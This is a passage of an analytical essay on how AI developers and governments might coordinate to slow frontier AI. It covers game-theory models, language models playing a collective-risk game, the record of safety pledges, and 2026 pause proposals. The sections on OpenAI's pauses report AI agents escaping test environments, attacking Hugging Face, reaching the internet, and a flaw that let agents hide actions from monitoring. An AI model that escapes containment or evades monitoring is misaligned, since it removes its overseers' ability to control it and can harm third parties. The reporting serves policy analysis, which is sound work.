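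The agreements work best when punishment slows the cheat much more than the punisher. For example, if a cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and a safe punisher's from 1 to 0.7, the punisher stays ahead. If both lose the same amount of speed, the punisher stops completely and some cheats survive. An outside institution can also punish cheats, with similar results. The effect on safety is weaker if the cheat's speed falls by only 0.5, because the cheat can still keep up with a safe team.

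Han and colleagues expect larger groups to behave much the same way. This may not hold if the danger is shared and the agreement can succeed without everyone, because a developer that refuses to join may then both escape the danger and win the prize.

### When racing brings the danger closer

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the speed of two AI developers determines when the danger begins. Each firm can choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed, and can change it at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm advances at full speed. While the leading firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits. Until one does, each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

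Suppose full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 30% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25% a year. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the annual risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety. With these invented numbers, the formulas give the following results.

| Annual risk above the threshold | Behaviour that can last |
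|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Racing |
| 2.5% to 15% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing |

The contest reading fits the first row, and the middle row resembles the 2008 game, in which groups could get stuck at success or at failure. When the risk exceeds 2.5%, both firms earn more if both pace, because most of what each gains by racing comes at the other's expense. But a firm facing a rival that always races gains by slowing down only when the risk exceeds 15%. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, these limits would fall to 1% and 6%, because firms would give up less by keeping to the threshold.

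If firms start late, they can lose the incentive to hold back while restraint is still possible. Suppose the annual risk is 10%, the firms discount future profits at 8% a year, and they are level with each other but above the threshold. They will pause only if they are no more than about five years of full-speed progress above it. Otherwise, both prefer to race. Even from five years above the threshold, safety takes almost ten years to catch up, and the firms face the danger throughout.

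Secrecy also makes pacing harder, because a firm that can work on a system unseen until release delays its rival's response. With the same numbers, pacing can last at 3% annual risk only if that delay is shorter than about eight and a half months. At 5% annual risk, the limit is about 3.4 years.

The firms in this model can restart after a pause, but in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart. There, the danger comes only from developing the technology further, as if disaster would occur at some unknown level of capability. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, backward induction implies that neither continues past the point at which it would stop if its rival had already stopped.

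But that point can come very late. Suppose profits respond to progress as before, and the annual risk of disaster starts at zero and rises by two percentage points with each year of progress. Two firms that could make a binding agreement would stop after two and a half years, when the cumulative chance of disaster is 6%. Competing firms would continue for 15 years, by which time it is 89%. They may never stop if they learn of each other's decisions too slowly, or if each doubts that the other is rational.

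### How long a pause can hold

A pause may also become harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Gan studies two rival countries that agree to stop advancing their AI but continue safety research. Their computing power keeps growing, so the later a country secretly resumes, the faster it can advance. The country that is behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's level if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after a year, and 5.7 months after two years.

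Monitoring has to discover a secret advance within that time. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, racing is worth 1, and an undetected advance is worth 3.2. A country caught in time ends up in the race, so cheating is worse than keeping the agreement if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32%. As the available time shrinks, monitoring must become more intensive to maintain that chance, but neither country will accept a monitoring cost above the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. The cost reaches this limit in month 19, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up.

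Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the limit to month 32, while doubling the cost would make the agreement impossible from the start. These numbers are illustrative, but in Gan's model each month of compliance makes it easier to gain by cheating, which conflicts with Schelling's argument that small steps build trust.

The result also depends on Gan's assumption that passing the paused leader is valuable in itself. In the same example, a follower that cheats from the start and goes undetected passes the leader, but the leader restarts in month 36 and still finishes first. If only the final prize matters, the follower gains much less by cheating.

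### Language models in the collective-risk game

Huynh and colleagues had five language models play the 2008 game, 3,950 times in all. When all six players were copies of one model, four of the five models gave about a fair share at every risk from 10% to 100%. Four also contributed when there was no risk and giving could only cost them money. Several models gave correct answers about which choice paid more at each risk level, but this hardly changed their contributions.

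Groups made up of the model Qwen3-235B reached the target in 2% of games. Their members usually gave €2 a round until the last round, when they gave nothing. Every group would have succeeded if its members had repeated their previous contributions. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave exact fair shares and always reached the target, but when a Qwen member replaced one Gemini member, they succeeded in 11 of 30 games. Groups that had given more than they needed to could still reach the target despite the same shortfall.

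These games always lasted ten rounds, so they don't show how the models would respond to a different timetable. The players also didn't know their partners' intentions, even when the partners followed a fixed script. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses games of one to five rounds and tells the model which rule its partner follows, so a poor choice can't come from a wrong guess about the partner.

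The results are weak evidence of what companies or governments would do. They matter more if people let such systems negotiate or allocate resources on their behalf. Huynh and colleagues also describe a study in which language models played a game about a race to develop AI. The models could recall the rules correctly and still calculate their expected payoffs poorly.

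## What became of AI commitments tied to a date or a condition

AI developers and governments have already made promises tied to a date or a condition. The record shows whether they did what they promised, and sometimes what they gave up to do it. It can't show what they would have done without the promise, because there is no second AI industry for comparison. Some promises are also much harder to keep than others. Publishing a safety document takes some staff time, while halting a training run delays a company's main product, so a company that publishes on time may still refuse to halt training.

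### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks from its most advanced AI. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which contains no penalty for missing the date.

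Along with their dated promise to publish, the companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In the extreme, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, keeps a list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, of who has published a framework. The table sorts the 16 original signatories by when their first framework appeared.

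| First framework | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| After Seoul and by the Paris summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Around the Paris summit, as a draft | xAI |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| None by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The xAI draft that METR links to is dated 20 February, just after the summit, and a finished version had replaced it by December. Of the four companies that joined the commitments later, Magic published a framework in 2024 and Nvidia had one by March 2025. Nvidia's framework was probably published after the summit, since METR still listed it as missing when xAI's draft was already out. 01.AI and MiniMax had published nothing by December. In total, 12 of the 20 signatories had a framework, but none of the three Chinese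 signatories did, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out.

The deadline can't explain the three frameworks that existed before anyone had promised them. It probably does explain when Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published, because all five did so within about a week of the summit's opening, which would be unlikely without a common deadline. This resembles the last-minute giving in the experiments. As with the intermediate targets, the deadline may have produced frameworks that would otherwise never have existed, or it may only have brought them forward. All 12 companies with a framework on METR's list had signed the commitments, but that doesn't show that signing led them to publish, because a company that is willing to publish is also more willing to sign.

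Publishing a framework was also the easiest part of the promise to keep. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that, as of March 2025, seven of the 12 published policies included conditions for halting development. One of the seven was from Magic, which was not an original signatory, so only six of the 16 original signatories had put these conditions, the most demanding part of the Seoul text, into their own policies.

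The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original signatories soon after the deadline. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every component, and six received an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, uses The Midas Project's tracker and counts six firms as having fully met the commitments. That count is generous, because the highest grade was Anthropic's B- and The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company.

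Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best was 34%. They acknowledge that this is a hard test for a young industry. However, a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of what each framework lacked was already in a competitor's.

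Their finding on wording matters more here than the scores. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say, so an outsider can't tell whether a company that continues development has broken its commitment.

Several companies also measure the risk of their systems against what competitors have released. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If two companies each allow themselves to match the riskiest system on the market, one lapse by either lowers the standard for both, and the rule has no provision for raising it again.

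Governments have since given these documents some legal force. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation is unclear. Large developers therefore can't opt out. But if delaying a model by a month would cost a company $100 million, a $1 million fine won't be enough to make it wait. The fine also gives companies a reason to promise less, as fined members could in the experiment by Del Ponte and colleagues by setting themselves loose limits.

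Companies have a mixed record on other voluntary promises too. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which they scored highest for marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and lowest for protecting their models from theft. Security is expensive, so this would fit the view that companies keep cheap promises first. But they may also have good reasons not to describe their security publicly, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean they did little.

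### Two appeals with dates

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Unlike the Seoul signatories, who chose a deadline for themselves, the letter's signatories set one for others. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They called for a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, during which laboratories would develop shared safety protocols. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't pause quickly.

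No leading laboratory announced such a pause, and no government imposed one. In May 2023, Google said it was training Gemini, its next large model. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

It is hard to judge an appeal by what happens next, as OpenAI's case shows. Its head, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. The letter may not have been the reason, since Altman criticised it on the same occasion and the company may not have been ready to begin.

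The appeal also lacked the features that helped in the experiments. Most of the people who signed would not have had to pause anything, so they gave up little by signing, and the laboratories learned nothing about one another's intentions from the signatures. A laboratory had no way to promise that it would pause if enough rivals did. If it paused alone, it would fall behind its rivals, and the signatories could not penalize it for continuing.

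The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly, is addressed to governments instead of companies. Its supporters want an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours that should never be allowed. Governments have not promised to meet that deadline, and there is no penalty for missing it.

The deadline has not passed, so it is too early to count the call as a failure, but the signs in mid-2026 were not encouraging. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July, less than six months before the deadline, speakers at a United Nations conference in Geneva were still warning of what would happen unless global governance quickly became stronger. No binding agreement on red lines seems to have been in place by then.

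### A legal deadline that moved

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, carries large fines, which the Seoul commitments and the two appeals lacked. A company that breaches the duties for high-risk AI can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is up to €300 million.

The duties begin in stages. In 2026, the EU changed the dates of the later ones through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

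| Duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was six days before the rules for high-risk uses would have applied.

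The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. This was a reasonable ground, since people may give up on a deadline they cannot meet, as the models of joint projects showed. But the postponement also rewarded companies that had put off the work, because they could now put it off again, while those that had paid to comply by the summer of 2026 had spent the money up to 16 months earlier than they had to. Companies that expect another extension have less reason to start early.

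The size of the fines may have added to the pressure for delay. A company facing a fine of €300 million has a strong reason to lobby for more time, whereas a company about to miss the Seoul deadline had no need to get the date moved, because missing it carried no penalty.

The postponed rules, however, mostly concern harm to individuals, for example from a faulty system for screening job applicants. The rules closest to a collective-risk dilemma are the duties for the most advanced models, which include managing large-scale risks, and these began on time in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The EU case therefore shows that a date written into law can be postponed, but not that the EU gave way on catastrophic risk.

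### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A conditional promise can last for years without requiring any sacrifice, because the condition may be a long way off. In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind what the policy required for models that capable. No outside body could penalise a breach, though a public breach would have damaged the company's reputation.

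A promise to pause development can work without leading to a pause, if the company prepares its safeguards in time to avoid one. Something like this may have happened in May 2025, when Anthropic applied stricter protections to its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. The protections were ready when the policy called for them, and development continued. It is impossible to say whether Anthropic would have built them as quickly without the pledge.

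Version 3.0 of the policy took effect in February 2026 and removed the pledge in its original form. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

One argument for the change is that a company that keeps a promise to stop regardless of what its rivals do may lose money without preventing a catastrophe, as in the earlier example with five developers. In Gan's model, however, a leader with a long head start can reduce the danger by pausing alone.

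But having a lead is a different condition from others cooperating. Suppose all five developers are within a few weeks of one another and each will pause only if it has a significant lead. None has one, so none pauses, even if all five would prefer a joint pause to a race. If each had promised to pause once three others made the same promise, four signatures would have brought the promises into effect. The new requirement of a lead therefore keeps the pledge in force when a developer would lose least by pausing, and drops it in a close race, when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners.

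The episode also exposes a weakness in any conditional promise that its maker can rewrite. In 2023, the pledge was easy for Anthropic to keep because its models were far from the most dangerous thresholds. As the models got closer, the company stood to lose more by keeping its word. Rivals who foresee this will discount the promise from the start, just as team members discount a deadline that they can vote to extend. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023. Each revision was an opportunity to loosen the terms, though many may have been sensible corrections.

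Axios reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The institute is hardly neutral, since it organised the 2023 letter and its panel includes prominent critics of the industry. But Stelling and colleagues had found in December 2025 that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic still received the highest overall grade, a C+, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

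### OpenAI's two pauses

Within weeks of that judgement, OpenAI paused some of its training, so a company may still pause even when a pledge has been weakened. In mid-July, an AI agent built on two of OpenAI's models had left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework.

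In response, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. OpenAI used the pause to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes Altman as saying that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

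The August pause, however, was not a promise tied to a date. OpenAI described it on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended and training had resumed under tighter controls (The Straits Times, *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*), so nobody outside the company could have held it to the two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, with no timetable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives 28 August as the restart date.

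A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time OpenAI said during the pause what would end it. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models |
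| Announced condition for restarting | None before it ended | Confidence in added safeguards |
| Length | Two weeks | 11 days |
| When the public learned that it was over | 18 August | 23 October |

The September pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments, and some succeeded. They found unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down models. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding what they were doing.

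A condition like this has an advantage over a date because it directs effort at the problem that caused the pause, whereas two weeks will pass whether or not anyone fixes it. The disadvantage is that someone has to decide when the condition is met, and here the company that was losing time made that decision itself. "Confidence" is also hard for an outsider to check. The pause with a condition was shorter than the one without, which could mean that OpenAI worked quickly or that it set a low bar.

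Both pauses required sacrifices from OpenAI, unlike publishing a framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant costs and delays to frontier research in August, when many workloads remained on hold until OpenAI could move them to safer environments. The new monitoring increased the computing needed to run the models it covered by an estimated 20%. OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), and the benefits of that work can outlast a pause.

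The pauses are still weak evidence that a developer will make sacrifices for a shared goal. OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company, so OpenAI risked legal claims, lost customers and further damage if it carried on unchanged. Much of the benefit of securing its systems went to OpenAI itself, whereas a player's €20 contribution in the 2008 game protected everyone equally. Developers in the race models of Han and colleagues also take more care when they would suffer the setback themselves. A stop of 11 or 14 days is also little evidence that a company could hold out for the months or years that a joint pause might need.

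The public learned of the restart more than three weeks after it happened. A rival that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have stayed paused during that time while OpenAI was training again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately found several vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

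## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development in stages

OpenAI's two pauses were its own decisions, and no rival had promised to join them. In the same months, people across the industry proposed ways for companies and governments to slow down together.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They write that AI research may soon be automated, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

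The employees want the ability to slow down later, so their statement sets no date and obliges nobody to slow down now. It may still help developers learn what others think. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, says he signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Conditional cooperators need that kind of knowledge, although signing requires little sacrifice.

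### Three steps and four levels

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan to slow AI development. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up work on its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet.

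In the first step, each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law prevents such agreements. In the third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps don't have to come in this order, and Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first.

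The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels within the third step. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, the third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the highest is a full pause. Amodei considers agreement on a global pause "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

Altman said the same day that he agreed on the need to slow down. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, quotes his promise that OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. Altman said he would have "more to share soon" but gave no date.

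On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results. None of these promises limits how fast a company develops AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is voluntary and does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method.

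Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and wider measures to pace development. He also announced that, even without a law, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company had also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and was holding back new frontier releases until it could detect misuse better.

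| Step | Who must act | Date or trigger | Can outsiders check it? | Cost of a breach | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises | Announced at Anthropic in October, no date at OpenAI | Yes, if evaluators can publish | Reputation | Each company |
| White House accord | Six companies | None | Partly, since auditors report to the company's board | Reputation | Each company |
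| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Each new model that advances the frontier | Probably, through evaluators | Reputation | Anthropic |
| Delayed training | Anthropic | January 2027 or later | Probably, through evaluators | Reputation | Anthropic |
| Longer wait set by law | Congress, then the companies | Each new frontier model, once a law exists | Through evaluators or an agency | Whatever the law sets | Congress |
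| Limits agreed in democracies | Companies and governments | None | Through evaluators | Not settled | Any party, unless a law binds it |
| Agreement with China | Both governments | None | Hard at the higher levels | Not settled | Either government |

Anthropic and the other companies can thus abandon every step already under way without a legal penalty. The steps that would bind them more firmly depend on others and have no date. The missing dates are a problem if Amodei is right about the danger, because 6 to 12 months from September 2026 is between March and September 2027. As in the games with an uncertain end, the safe course would be to finish by March 2027, the earliest date.

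### What a waiting period slows down

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the terms of Anthropic's 14-day wait. The wait begins when training ends, and safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

A 14-day wait delays the next model by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous one. Suppose a new model would make research *g* times as fast. During a wait of *w* days, researchers do work that would have taken *w*/*g* days with the new model, so they lose *w*(1 − 1/*g*) days. The table shows the resulting delay to the next model.

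| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait delays development only a little while each model improves research slightly, but by almost its full length if AI starts to speed up research many times over. This makes it useful as a rule against runaway self-improvement. The wait also gives people time to study a model before it helps build another.

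Häggström finds Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait hopelessly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. Six legal waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most about 12 to 18 months, which might be enough by Amodei's measure.

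The delay to training is a larger sacrifice for now because Anthropic loses the full six weeks. Amodei calls it "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no safety or security incident prompted it and that Anthropic will extend it if its security and alignment work isn't far enough along by January.

### Evaluators as a first contribution

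Anthropic took about a month to carry out its first step. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public. Another evaluator, SecureBio, has less access and needs approval to publish.

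Anthropic acted without waiting for anyone else, which looks like the small, visible first contribution that Schelling recommended. Altman's promise to do the same resembles the response of a conditional cooperator.

AI companies have no display of their rivals' restraint like the one in the 2008 game, but evaluators could provide it. Admitting evaluators doesn't slow AI development, though, and by itself it adds little to the restraint that would keep the danger low. The 14-day wait and the delayed training do slow development, so they correspond to the players' first €2 contributions.

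Rivals will have more trust in each step Anthropic takes to slow down if they soon learn that it has happened. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, mutual restraint can collapse when detection is slow. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, though these would best reveal its pace. METR could avoid revealing those secrets by publishing only the dates when a model finished training and when Anthropic first used it for research on later models.

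A rival would then have to match Anthropic's step, and Anthropic would have to make its next step depend on that. Suppose OpenAI and Google both admitted evaluators and adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic could move to 30 days, invite the others to follow, and return to 14 if they didn't. Each company would risk about two more weeks of delay per model and would still have something to withhold. Anthropic has so far said only that it hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time.

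Students in Cologne gave nearly twice as much when they could commit in small, frequent amounts, which offers some encouragement for slowing AI development in stages. But in Gallier and Sturm's experiment, people who could never reduce their contributions started much lower. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a clause stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A company that expects its voluntary practice to become the legal minimum has a reason to promise little. Anthropic, however, asked for a legal wait at least four times as long as its own, which makes sense if it is willing to wait longer when its rivals must wait too.

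The display could also be unreliable. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He would treat the arrangement as a pilot and judge it by whether the number of evaluators grows with the models' abilities. Six people could more easily verify one simple promise, such as the wait, than judge everything the company does.

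The evaluators may also lack independence, because the companies choose them. CNA adds that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open in later negotiations. It is less clear how much progress OpenAI had made on its own promise by December.

### Going first while rivals continue

A company that slows down alone may hand its rivals an advantage. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker notes, while Anthropic was putting off its next training run. Anthropic announced the delay only on 30 November, so the releases don't show that Google refused to follow, but they do show that a rival needs to change its plans very little when one company holds back.

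Amodei replies that good practices spread through competition. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this "race to the top" works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to improve how others race. If he is right that even Anthropic's best practices remain badly inadequate, spreading them does not justify the racing.

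A private reward for caution would change the incentives in a collective-risk dilemma, because a member would get back part of what it contributed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the wait and the delay. One morning's prices prove little, but if investors do reward caution, other companies have a selfish reason to copy it, and each cautious step is weaker evidence that a company would make a real sacrifice.

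### Agreements that antitrust law may forbid

Waiting together would keep each company from falling behind its rivals, but US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. A pact to train or release models later could count as such an agreement, even if its purpose were safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

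Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The New Indian Express reports that he wants an antitrust waiver. In an earlier paper, *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed a five-step scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities and other developers pause related work. They too saw antitrust law as an obstacle.

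Antitrust law also makes conditional promises harder, because a court would probably treat one among rivals as an agreement between them. Anthropic can adopt a 14-day wait on its own without making an agreement. But even a public offer to wait longer if others do might count as an invitation to collude, so a lawyer would want to review the schedule suggested above before anyone announced it. Common safety standards are easier to defend legally than limits on output, and the companies already meet under the accord to set such standards.

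Congress could order every company to observe the same wait. The companies would then not need to reach an agreement, and none would have to fear being the only one to wait. But a mandate raises another objection, about who controls the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI company Argil, complains that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write rules that keep newcomers out. Applying the wait only to models that advance the frontier would spare most newcomers, but it would not settle who supervises the regulator.

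### A president who rejects limits

Congress would also have to deal with Trump. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump dismissed the September plan, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In November, he still opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, though he also said that "we have to watch it". His signature on the accord is consistent with both statements. He has accepted audits, which don't slow development, but rejected limits on its pace.

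The AI Futures Project, a research group, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could already require companies to slow down with almost no preparation, although preparing would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. The obstacle is therefore more political than practical, and a later president or Congress could require a slowdown without waiting for new technology.

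States might act sooner. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He adds, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and supports, that obeying such a law shouldn't protect companies from liability for harm they cause through carelessness. Liability is a weaker deterrent, though, against a disaster so large that the company wouldn't survive to pay.

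### Bringing in China

A US law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead over them at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If each new generation of American models arrived 60 to 90 days later, and Chinese companies kept their pace, the lead would disappear after two to six generations. This is the worst case because, as the table of delays shows, a wait usually sets a developer back by less than its full length, and a follower that copies the leader slows down too.

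Amodei's plan combines slowing down with keeping the lead over China as large as possible by limiting chip exports and protecting better against theft. As in Gan's model, a longer lead makes pausing alone more useful. But each measure that widens the lead may make China less willing to join the third step. The New Indian Express cites a race model in which a trailing country stops exploiting the leader's pause when it fears a catastrophe more, rather than when it has fewer chips.

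The plan's language may also make cooperation harder. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, which described the proposal as an attempt to preserve US dominance and shut China out of global AI governance. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter by Falcucci to The Straits Times, argues that a country labelled a "grave danger" is unlikely to negotiate. He would begin talks with what both sides could lose. His advice fits the collective-risk game, though it doesn't remove the reward for winning the AI race.

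The US and Chinese governments have meanwhile made a small start. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that they agreed in September to a dialogue about AI that was to meet by November. They seem to have kept roughly to that date. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue now existed and the two sides were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release.

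Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Xi called more broadly for AI to remain "under human control", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA notes that the military understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, so neither side could easily prove a breach.

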